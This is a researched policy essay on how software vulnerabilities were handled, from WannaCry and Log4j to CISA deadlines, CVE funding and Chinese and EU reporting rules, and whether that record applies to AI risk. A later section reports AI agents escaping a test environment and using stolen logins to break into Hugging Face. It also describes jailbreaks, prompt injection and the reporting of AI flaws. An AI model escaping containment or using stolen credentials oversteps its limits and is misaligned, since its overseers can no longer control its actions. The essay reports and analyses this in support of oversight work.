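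### EternalBlue and WannaCry, 2017

The NSA developed EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. It let anyone who could connect to that service on a vulnerable computer run their own code there, without a password or the user clicking on anything. This made it useful for spying and for worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine.

The NSA has never publicly confirmed how long it had the exploit. The Washington Post, citing former officials, reported in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. Some officials had asked whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft, but the intelligence it produced was too valuable to give up. The agency warned Microsoft only after learning that somebody had stolen the exploit.

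| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch for the versions of Windows it still supports |
| 17 March | NHS Digital, which runs national IT services for England's health service, tells local organisations to install it |
| 14 April | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers publishes EternalBlue |
| 28 April | NHS Digital repeats its alert |
| 12 May, about 07:45 UTC | The WannaCry worm starts spreading |
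| 12 May, about 15:00 UTC | Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registers a web address that stops most of the damage |

WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread, encrypted the files on each computer it reached and demanded about $300 in bitcoin to unlock them. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that WannaCry hit 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility.

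The patch had been out for 59 days. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have installed the patch. Microsoft also released a free patch for Windows XP and other retired versions within about a day of the outbreak.

Hutchins, who was on holiday that week, obtained a copy of the worm and saw that it tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody owned. He bought the address for about $10, as he often did with such addresses, to count infected machines. He did not know that the worm checked the address before encrypting anything and shut itself down if it got an answer. Once the address worked, most new infections did no harm. This did not recover files the worm had already encrypted or protect networks that blocked it from reaching the address. A variant with a different address appeared within days, and another researcher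 registered that address.

No government had asked Hutchins to do this, and he needed nobody's permission. Luck played a large part, because the worm's authors could easily have left the check out. Freund was similarly lucky to find the XZ backdoor.

### Who was in charge at the NHS

The worm disrupted about a third of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for England's National Health Service (NHS) and infected nearly 600 GP practices, according to the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament. The NHS estimated that it had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. In five areas, emergency patients had to travel further to a hospital that could take them. Many organisations had lost email or switched it off, so staff coordinated by telephone and WhatsApp.

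Although the NHS is a state service, NHS Digital could not make hospital trusts act on its alerts to patch, and the health department had no formal way of checking which trusts had. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts, and none had passed. The department had a plan for a cyberattack but had never rehearsed it with local organisations, so in the first hours nobody was sure who should lead.

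NHS Digital had sent its first alert three days after the patch came out, which was quick compared with the earlier cases. The trusts that ignored it behaved much like the private companies that were slow to patch Log4j. Public ownership made little difference when nobody had both the power to require patching and the means to check that it was done.

The NSA's decision mattered more. If it had reported the flaw in 2012, Microsoft would presumably have patched it, and the fix would have had five years to spread instead of 59 days. Computers replaced or rebuilt in that time would have come with the fix. The exploit did produce intelligence, whose value outsiders cannot judge, and the late warning did some good because it let Microsoft publish a patch a month before the leak. But in June 2017 another piece of malware, NotPetya, used EternalBlue along with other methods and caused damage that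 the White House put at about $10 billion.

### How the United States decides whether to disclose a flaw

US agencies are supposed to decide together, through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. The process dates from 2010, but the public heard little about it until after Heartbleed, when the White House responded to Bloomberg's report that the NSA had known of that flaw. The White House published the rules in November 2017, six months after WannaCry.

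An agency that learns of a flaw nobody has made public submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat has one working day to notify the other agencies, which then have five to say whether they have an interest in it. Interested agencies then have up to seven working days to agree on whether to tell the vendor. If they can't agree, a board decides by majority vote. Its members come from the intelligence agencies and from departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Energy, whose concerns are mainly defensive. They consider how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and what the government would lose by disclosing it. Each year, the board reviews the flaws it has kept secret.

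The process is supposed to take under three weeks, which is fast enough. Its main weakness is that some flaws never enter it. The rules exempt flaws that the government obtained under agreements forbidding disclosure. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into a dead gunman's iPhone but did not submit the flaw, saying it had bought the tool without the technical details.

Outsiders also have little information for judging the results. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. The intelligence agencies later reported that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which had already been through the process in earlier years. They did not publish how many flaws the government kept secret.

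Keeping a flaw secret makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find it, and AI has made that harder to assume. When a few dollars can buy a fair chance of rediscovering a flaw, reviewing the decision to keep it secret once a year seems not often enough.

### The Log4j order and the agency that missed it

On 17 December 2021, a week after Apache published its first Log4j fix, CISA issued an emergency directive to federal civilian agencies. The Cyber Safety Review Board summarised it as an order to deal with the flaw within two weeks, but CISA's *ED 22-02* (2021) was stricter for the most exposed systems. By 17:00 on 23 December, agencies had to list every system that accepted data from the internet, find the affected software on those systems, and then update it, apply an approved stopgap or take it off the network. They also had to assume that intruders had already got in, and look for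 them. Reports were due on 28 December.

Hardly anyone can order a private company to disconnect software, and such an order removes the excuse that no patch exists. But agencies still had to find out where they had Log4j. The directive required them to check CISA's public list of affected products, which outsiders had helped build, and to request the addition of any missing product. Agencies also had to wait for vendors to update their products. The directive did not cover the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

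Eric Goldstein, a senior CISA official, soon praised an "extraordinary" federal response. He said agencies had fixed thousands of internet-connected systems and that none was known to have suffered a break-in, Federal News Network reported. A CISA spokesperson then clarified that some large agencies were still working through the fixes, according to MeriTalk.

One agency had left a VMware Horizon server unpatched. CISA (2022) and the FBI announced that November that hackers working for the Iranian government had broken in through Log4Shell, installed a program that mined cryptocurrency, and reached the machine that controls logins for the whole network. CyberScoop's *Iranian hackers use Log4Shell to mine crypto on federal computer system* reported that they got in that February, more than a month after the deadline. SC Media's *Iranian compromise of federal network demonstrates enduring nature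 of Log4j* reported that US officials did not respond until June. The government did not name the agency, but The Washington Post, citing anonymous sources, identified it as the Merit Systems Protection Board, a small body that hears federal employees' appeals.

The order may have prevented many other break-ins, so one missed server does not mean it failed. But the agency had been told to patch and to look for break-ins, and for about four months neither step removed these intruders.

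Agencies acted quickly on a later order, but some installed the wrong updates. On 25 September 2025, while attackers were exploiting flaws in Cisco firewalls, CISA gave agencies until the end of the next day to update the devices and disconnect any that Cisco no longer supported. Seven weeks later, CISA went through the agencies' progress reports and found devices that they had marked as "patched" but had updated to a version that was still vulnerable, The Record reported. Some agencies had been unable to find the latest software, so CISA published a list of the minimum safe versions, according to SecurityWeek. Agencies might have avoided the mistake if CISA had published the list with the order.

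### Do deadlines work?

The KEV catalogue is the best place to test whether orders speed up patching, because everyone can read the list but only federal civilian agencies have to meet its deadlines. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE identifier, there is credible evidence of attacks, and a patch or other remedy exists. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, an article for CISA by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, describes these checks and how the agency's analysts sometimes have to press a vendor to finish a patch before they can list the flaw.

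These rules keep the list short and credible, but they also delay any order based on it until after attacks have started. CISA listed React2Shell two days after the first attempts to exploit it. The agency can issue emergency directives without waiting for a listing, but it issues few of them.

*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), by Edwards of the security-rating company Bitsight, compares federal agencies with everyone else. It uses Bitsight's internet scans, which can show when a vulnerable system appears and disappears. Goldstein and colleagues made a similar comparison using CISA's own data.

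| Measure | Under orders | Not under orders | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical flaws with a one-week deadline that organisations fixed on time | 53.6% | 34.2% | Edwards |
| Fall in the share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more | 72% | 31% | Goldstein and colleagues |

Across all the deadlines, federal agencies fixed 63% more of the flaws on time than other organisations did, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Edwards concludes that binding directives are improving agencies' performance.

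That is probably true, but organisations were not assigned to the two groups at random, and the groups differ in other ways. Edwards found that organisations with more employees fix listed flaws faster, and many federal agencies are very large. Agencies can also see their unpatched listed flaws on a federal dashboard, so they get information along with the order. The study covers only about a fifth of the catalogue and only internet-facing systems, where patching is usually easiest to check from outside. It has no measurements of the same agencies from before the deadlines existed.

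Government bodies as a group, including states and cities as well as federal agencies, were among the slowest to patch, which supports Edwards. Being part of government therefore does not by itself explain the federal lead, although a federal department usually has more money and staff than a city.

CISA's figures usefully compare before and after, but CISA was assessing its own programme, and the article gives only percentage changes, not starting levels. The second group consisted of state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators that had signed up for CISA's free scanning service, so they were probably more motivated than average. They improved by 31% without any order. A public list and regular scans may have achieved that much, and the order may explain part of the remaining difference.

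The catalogue seems to influence organisations that do not have to obey it. Edwards found that half of all detected cases of listed flaws were gone within 174 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Much of that gap comes from severity, because the catalogue contains twice the proportion of critical flaws. But organisations still fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times faster than other critical ones. Publicity may explain some of this, since flaws that attackers use also get into the news. Listed flaws that criminals had used for ransomware disappeared about 2.5 times faster than other listed flaws.

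Even under orders, agencies missed the deadline for nearly half of the critical flaws they had a week to fix, and they faced no penalty. Only 0.44% of Heartbleed cases disappeared by CISA's deadline, because the remaining vulnerable machines had been neglected for years. Legal pressure seems to speed up typical patching but leave many of the slowest cases unpatched.

### Three days for the worst flaws

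CISA's newer deadlines focus on fewer flaws. CISA (2026) cited the growing use of AI as one reason for its June directive, since attackers may now need less time to turn a patch into an exploit. According to Tenable, the directive replaces a single deadline per flaw with 16 categories. Agencies sort flaws by whether the system faces the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control the attack gives them.

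Agencies have three days to fix flaws in the most dangerous category, and they must also check the affected systems for signs that somebody got in before the patch. The law firm Wiley calls three days "extremely aggressive" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* and points out that the deadline assumes a patch or stopgap already exists. When the Copy Fail exploit came out, many distributions did not have a patch for agencies to install.

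CISA can ask for such speed because it rarely does. At one large agency, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day category, and the agency could leave 60% until its next routine upgrade, according to Paubox, a company that sells secure email. The new deadlines become binding on 7 December 2026, so it is too early to know how many agencies will meet them.

Organisations in general, by contrast, fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and their median time to do so rose to 43 days, according to Paubox. Tenable attributes the 26% figure to Verizon's annual study of data breaches. Part of the fall may come from a heavier workload. An industry expert quoted by SecurityBrief said that the catalogue had reached 1,484 flaws and that additions in 2025 were about 20% above the trend of the previous two years. If teams cannot keep up, a shorter deadline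 for every flaw would probably make little difference, which is a good argument for CISA's decision to shorten the deadlines for only a few.

### China's reporting rule and the Alibaba episode

China's rules on flaws in network products took effect on 1 September 2021, less than three months before an Alibaba engineer found Log4Shell. A company must report a flaw in its own product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The ministry shares the reports with the police ministry's cybersecurity centre and the national response team. The rules encourage but do not require others who find flaws to report them to the ministry. They forbid people to pass unpublished details to any foreigner other than the product's maker.

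On this reading, the engineer was free to write to Apache. It is less clear whether Alibaba also had a duty to tell the ministry. Log4j was not its product, but its cloud service presumably used the library, and Chinese officials may have thought that was enough to create a duty.

An attaché at the Chinese embassy in Washington, speaking for the ministry, told the Board that Alibaba notified the ministry on 13 December 2021. That was 19 days after Alibaba's engineer told Apache about the flaw and three days after Apache published its fix. In a notice that December, the ministry said it had heard about the flaw on 9 December from other security organisations.

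The punishment is much less certain. Chinese newspapers reported on 22 December 2021 that the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the company had been slow to report the flaw. The Board found no public official explanation, and when it asked the Chinese government about sanctions, the government sent a statement about Log4j that did not answer the question. The reports may well be accurate, but the Board's record contains no official confirmation of the penalty or the reason for it.

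If Alibaba had told the ministry within two days of finding the flaw, the Chinese state would have known about it roughly two weeks before users had a patch. It could have warned Chinese operators or passed the flaw to its own hackers. The Board worried about the second possibility, and feared that the reported punishment would discourage researchers in China from telling foreign projects about flaws. The state did not get this early notice from Alibaba, and the Board found no sign that Chinese government hackers had used Log4Shell before 9 December.

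Evidence from other cases is suggestive but indirect. Microsoft argued in 2022 that the rule had probably helped increase Chinese state hackers' use of flaws unknown to the vendor. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, argued in 2023 that the reports also reach a body linked to China's main intelligence service. Neither could trace a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack. The United States was in a weak position to complain because it kept its own secret stock of flaws.

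A two-day reporting rule lets one office see many flaws at once. Nobody had that view when Google and Codenomicon both knew about Heartbleed. That office could notice when two teams had found the same flaw and warn the right people. But researchers abroad would have to trust it not to use what it learned, and a ministry that shares its reports with the police will struggle to earn that trust.

### Europe's narrower rule

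The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires less. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU must report severe security incidents and any flaws in their products that attackers are already exploiting. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) sets out who must report. The rule does not require a company to report a flaw that its engineers find and fix before attackers exploit it.

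A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report later. According to *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide from the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the warning only has to include the fact that something reportable has happened and the countries where the product is on sale. Manufacturers must also inform affected users, though not necessarily the public. Each report goes through one website and reaches ENISA and a national response team simultaneously. The national team is normally the one in the country where the company has its main base.

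In October 2023, while EU lawmakers were negotiating the plan, dozens of security experts signed an open letter warning that governments would collect unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse and thieves could steal. The leak of EternalBlue shows that theft is a real danger even at a very secretive agency. The final law limits the risk by covering only flaws that at least one attacker already knows. It also lets a response team hold a report back from its counterparts in special circumstances, and the European Commission lists a separate legal act on when teams may do this.

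The rule would have been of limited help in the cases so far. Volunteers maintain many of the libraries involved, and they are not manufacturers. According to ENISA's factsheet, organisations that support open-source projects must also report, to the extent that they take part in developing a product, but ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* indicates that this duty had not yet started when the platform opened. Because reporting is required only once a flaw is exploited, the authorities would have heard about React2Shell around the time that Cloudflare and Amazon were already watching the attacks.

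The platform opened on time, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026). As of early December 2026, there do not appear to be public figures for how many reports have come in, how many met the 24-hour limit or how many led to a faster warning. The first useful evidence will be how long after a manufacturer's report operators in other countries hear of the flaw.

### One contract behind every number

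The distributed response uses a central system for identifying flaws. Its advisories, scanners and mailing lists all refer to flaws by CVE identifier, and CISA will not add a flaw to the KEV catalogue without one. Hundreds of organisations assign the identifiers, but MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the CVE programme under a single contract with CISA.

On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that funding for its CVE contract would run out the next day. It told KrebsOnSecurity that the website would stay up but would add no new entries after 16 April (*Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database*, 2025). Late that night CISA used an option in the contract to extend it (Nextgov, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025). The extension ran for 11 months, according to Government Technology.

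Matt Hartman, a senior official, later wrote for CISA that there had been "no funding issue, but rather a contract administration issue", and added, correctly, that the programme had never stopped. But the cause made little difference to those who depended on the numbers, because an administrative lapse would have halted new entries just as a budget cut would.

Other people started on substitutes within hours. VulnCheck reserved 1,000 CVE numbers so that it could keep assigning them. People involved in the programme announced a new non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to take it over from the US government. CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* described several rival organisations forming, and ENISA opened a European database of flaws that May. A second system would protect against the failure of the first, but CVE numbers are useful because everybody uses the same ones.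 If three bodies number the same flaw differently, a defender has to work out that three warnings are about one problem.

The contract now looks safer. Brumfield reported in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (March 2026) that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated it and removed the approaching expiry date. Her sources said the programme seemed to have moved from optional spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. A copy of her report on longform.social quotes the programme board's January minutes, which record an assurance that there would be "no funding cliff in March". The programme still depends on a single US agency, which has been losing staff.

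The second central part is the National Vulnerability Database, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. NIST's analysts add severity scores and lists of affected products that scanners can read to new CVE entries. In February 2024 NIST cut this work back sharply, and VulnCheck found that by May more than 90% of the entries published since the cutback were still waiting for analysis. NIST hired a contractor and hoped to clear the backlog by the end of September, but missed that date.

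The number of new entries grew from about 40,000 in all of 2024 to more than twice that by early November 2026. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry and began giving priority to flaws in the KEV catalogue, in software that the federal government uses and in other critical software. This is sensible triage, and CISA made the same choice with its deadlines, but it leaves people who use less prominent software less protected. If a hospital's booking system contains a small library with a flaw that meets none of NIST's tests, the hospital's scanner may lack the data to detect it until attackers have begun using it.

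## Does the record carry over to dangerous AI developments?

CISA's orders made federal agencies patch somewhat faster, but from Heartbleed to Log4Shell, people under no one's command did most of the repairs. Some people who debate AI governance hope that dangerous AI developments could be handled in a similar way. They argue that independent actors have repeatedly found dangerous software flaws, written fixes within days or weeks and protected most of the systems at risk. They reason that many people, including researchers, rival companies, journalists and governments, would also be watching a dangerous AI model or a reckless developer, and should be able to spot the danger and contain it without an authority to direct them.

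How well the record carries over depends on the danger. A weakness that lets users prompt a chatbot into breaking its safety rules is quite like a software flaw. The resemblance is only partial when a criminal uses a capable model to attack a power grid or make a pathogen, or when a developer builds a system that its own staff can't control. The differences matter more as the possible damage grows.

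### Who has argued something like this

Few people appear to have made exactly that argument. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommended resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, as the main approach to catastrophic risks from AI. They also warned that drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse.

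The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* uses software security as a precedent for handling AI risks. When worms began spreading through networks and causing billions of dollars in damage, companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically, making browsers and operating systems safer, and patching better, rather than by restricting access to computers. Automated tools have long found flaws on a scale that no human can match. These tools stayed freely available, and defenders benefited more than attackers because they had deeper access to their own systems.

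The cases support much of this. But patching had not improved enough by 2017 to stop WannaCry, which spread through a flaw that already had a patch. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition was painful and that government action might have reduced the harm. The resilience they propose also requires a lot from government, including new laws, money for schools and hospitals to defend themselves, and early warning systems. They call the US government's record on this underwhelming.

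Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a permanent ban on the spread of a dangerous ability would need ever more intrusive enforcement and would still fail. Each leading model costs more to train than the last, but the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop a couple of years later. Toner proposes using the limited time before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", when defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. They might train power grid operators, stockpile protective equipment or screen orders for synthetic DNA.

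An adaptation buffer is much like an embargo, and the software record suggests how one can go wrong. The fix for Copy Fail was public for four weeks while most distributions did nothing, because nobody had told them it was urgent. Project Glasswing was the kind of buffer Toner describes. Anthropic gave selected defenders a powerful model before the public had it, but seven months later open-source maintainers had patched only a fraction of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, so the benefit of a buffer is limited by how fast the people who have to use it can work.

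Others want to strengthen defence more generally. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that society should speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and avoid concentrating control of them. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* predicts that AI defence will look more like cybersecurity or fraud prevention than arms control. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues sort measures by whether they avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy it afterwards. They present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI development, which they think will become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

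Most of these writers limit their claims about adaptation. Toner expects it to struggle if several new threats arrive within a few years, and is "much less sanguine" that it would work against AI systems that escape human control, because nobody has experience with that. According to Coinlive's summary of his post, Buterin also wants legal liability for AI users and developers, and a way to impose a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial-scale hardware. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience for the widest range of risks. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the assumptions that make this seem safe, including that advanced AI will spread slowly through society and that people can control it without making sure it shares their aims.

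### One failure may be enough

The best-known version of the opposing case is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear explosion at home from simple materials. Among billions of people, a few would have done it, however responsibly everyone else behaved. He concludes that surviving such a discovery would take far more effective policing and global governance than the world has, though he recognises that such powers could lead to tyranny.

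On this view, the software record is a history of grey balls. Two months after Heartbleed became public, 3.1% of popular HTTPS sites were still vulnerable. That was a good result because the neglected sites mostly endangered themselves and their users, but it would have been terrible if any one of them could have destroyed a city. The people responding to software flaws have also learned mainly from failure. OpenSSL got full-time developers after Heartbleed, and after the XZ backdoor, systemd's developers cut back the libraries it loads. Nobody can count on learning this way if the first failure is a catastrophe.

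Anderljung and Hazell reach a milder conclusion in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*. They expect that restricting access to some AI capabilities will become increasingly necessary as systems improve. Anderljung also co-wrote *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, so a person can consistently want both restrictions and stronger defences.

The most direct criticism of borrowing from software security came out of a 2019 argument over GPT-2, a model that generates text. OpenAI held back the largest version and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Critics, drawing on the same field, replied that malicious people would build such models anyway and that defenders needed access to prepare. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) pointed out that these arguments depend on particular features of software. A programmer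 can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves.

Other fields lack those features. Publishing facts about a virus does less good if nobody can make a vaccine, as with HIV. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and he knew of no simple defence except giving up master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably improves security less in AI than in software.

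Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about publishing research, and they were more optimistic about patching than the record supports. Log4Shell and Copy Fail show that a complete fix can be slow to reach users even when it is free. If AI dangers are harder to fix than software flaws, they are being compared with a record that is already worse than Shevlane and Dafoe assumed.

### Why 97% can be plenty or far too little

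In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer explained why the same degree of cooperation can solve one problem and fail at another. He imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everyone, so raising the other stretches doesn't help. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Scott Barrett applied the idea to international cooperation in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Health workers had to eliminate smallpox from every country, because any country that still had cases could have reinfected the rest.

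In an additive problem, by contrast, each contribution reduces the harm by a little, whatever anyone else does. Patching websites is mostly additive.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each participant independently has a 97% chance of doing what it should. If a million website operators have to install a patch, about 970,000 do and 3% of the sites remain exposed, which most people would call a success. Now suppose that ten AI developers must all refrain from some dangerous step, and that one lapse causes the full harm. The chance that all ten refrain is 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 74%. With twenty developers it is about 54%. For a 97% chance that all ten refrain, each would need about a 99.7% chance of refraining.

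The calculation assumes that the developers decide independently, but they probably would not. If they all obey the same law or share the same worry, the chance that all of them comply could rise towards 97%. Competition can lower that chance, because one company that doesn't comply gives the others a reason to do the same. The calculation also treats the developers as equally capable, although only two or three of them may be able to take a dangerous step.

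Hirshleifer described a third situation, in which only the best effort counts. If several gun crews fire at one incoming missile, a single hit is enough. Finding a hidden danger is often like this. Freund found the XZ backdoor alone, and Hutchins stopped most of WannaCry's damage by registering one web address. If 50 people looked independently and each had a one in ten chance of noticing a danger, at least one would notice it more than 99% of the time. But real observers often share blind spots. Log4j's dangerous feature sat in public code for eight years.

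This explains a good deal of the software record. Independent actors do best when one success is enough, and they do well when most people's efforts add up. They do badly when everyone must act, as the systems left unpatched in every case show. Software security can also depend on its weakest link. Iranian hackers got into a US agency's network through one neglected server.

AI dangers also differ in how much one company can do alone. If one company stops its chatbot from leaking users' data, those users are safer whatever its rivals do. But a person who wants help making a pathogen needs only one model that will give it, so careful companies cannot make up for a careless one. A system that could copy itself across the internet would create the same problem.

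Kapoor and Narayanan have a good reply about pathogens. Instructions alone do not make a weapon, because the attacker must also buy materials, get access to equipment and have practical skill, and society can put a barrier at each stage. If three barriers worked independently and each stopped 80% of attempts, fewer than 1% would get through all three. The reply is weaker than it looks, because a single gap can defeat some barriers. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA fails if the attacker finds one supplier that doesn't screen.

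### What outsiders can see

Anyone could scan a website for Heartbleed, and Freund could download XZ Utils and compare its releases with its public code. An outsider who suspects a problem in a company's AI model can usually examine only the model's answers. The company holds the training data, the results of its own tests and the records of how people use the model. If it uses a model only internally, outsiders may not know that the model exists. People can download open-weight models, whose numerical parameters the developer has published, and run any test they like. But nobody can read the parameters as a programmer reads code, so access to them reveals less than access to XZ's code did.

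In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, an unusually high level of access to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing information. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check how well the evidence supports them. The evidence was also hard to interpret, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to combine it.

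Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. This is a real concern, as it is in software, where details that help defenders also help attackers. But an embargo on a software flaw ends once there is a patch, and anyone can then check the finder's work, whereas a trade secret about AI research has no such end point. If the evidence stays secret, readers must trust METR as CISA's partners trusted its advice on Log4Shell, but without being able to test the product themselves.

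### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside inspection also depends on insiders who are willing to talk, as a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed. In July the company had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen logins to break into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in search of information they needed for a task. At OpenAI's request, METR investigated independently and published a detailed report in late August.

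The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. OpenAI said it had dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information and had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly broke its policies (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. In a public statement on 9 October, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

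The three dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it had fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang wrote that the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said that she had received the access for recruiting work, and that the IT department never removed it, although she had asked it to when she no longer needed the access. Balesni believes that the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking to the press or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI might use the case to end METR's work or to give outside auditors much less access.

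The public evidence does not show who is right. An AI company needs rules about confidential information, and OpenAI may have had sound reasons for enforcing them. It has not published the details, so outsiders cannot compare its account with the researchers'.

For the comparison with software, who was in a position to report matters more than who was right. People who find software flaws usually work for someone other than the software's maker. Mayer and Davidson did not need Meta's approval to look for React2Shell, and Freund's employer had no stake in XZ Utils. With an AI model, only the developer's staff have much of the information outsiders need, and they can lose their jobs over how they share it. Even if OpenAI acted properly, other employees could reasonably become more cautious about what they tell an auditor. The Hugging Face inquiry also shows that outside inspection can work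 when a company invites it, since METR's report appeared within about two months.

### How companies handle reports of AI flaws

The software approach carries over most directly to flaws that strangers report to AI companies. Two common flaws are jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its safety rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, much as one flaw in Log4j affected thousands of products.

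The channels for reporting flaws in AI are much less developed than those for software. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and public databases, and consulted 49 experts. Three of the systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The number of questions ranged from 7 on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on MITRE's. Researchers who had found flaws affecting several companies asked Longpre's team where to report them, and the team often had to name several places, each with its own form.

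Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, even when a competitor's model could plausibly have the same weakness. If the finder tells only one company, the others may never hear of it. NCSC-FI and Google likewise each knew about Heartbleed without knowing that the other did, but both reports reached OpenSSL because that one project maintained the flawed code. When a jailbreak works on four companies' models, there is no single maintainer to report it to.

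Many AI companies have no channel for reporting flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, searched for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no way to report a flaw at 36% of them, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Policies treated prompt injection as a valid subject for a report 71% of the time, but jailbreaking only 27% of the time. Companies may still handle jailbreaks elsewhere, as Google does by sending reports of content violations to a separate channel, but people who find a jailbreak are left unsure whether the company wants the report.

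Piao and colleagues also describe an earlier test of the process, in which a team led by Boucher told several providers of commercial language software that one invisible change to a piece of text could make their models fail. The team got little response, and most of the providers did not fix the problem at the time.

The remedies that researchers propose closely copy software security. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes coordination centres where organisations would subscribe to reports on chosen subjects. Meta might subscribe to reports that mention its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity. Longpre and colleagues built a form, also called FLARE-AI, that lets a finder write one report and send it to many developers, agencies and databases. Several of these recipients have committed to connecting their systems to it. Its effect on reporting is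 still unknown, and its designers list measuring that as future work. They describe the reporting of AI flaws as "decades behind" that of software flaws. That seems fair, although the missing pieces are mostly forms, contacts and habits, which take much less work to put in place than rewriting Log4j-dependent products did.

### Fixing a model, or taking it back

A software patch corrects a mistake in particular lines of code, but a jailbreak usually can't be traced to particular lines, because the model learned its behaviour from enormous amounts of text. The developer can retrain the model or put a filter in front of it, but some other wording may still work. These measures are more like the firewall rules that companies used against React2Shell, which skilled researchers repeatedly got past. A dangerous ability is even harder to fix. If a model is very good at finding flaws in software,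 there is no mistake to correct, and the developer can't remove the ability without making the model worse at honest security work.

The company that runs a hosted model can change it, restrict it or switch it off for everybody in one step, because users reach it over the internet. Log4j's volunteers never had that power over their software, though Cloudflare had similar power over its own network during React2Shell. If the company acts, no users are left on an unpatched version.

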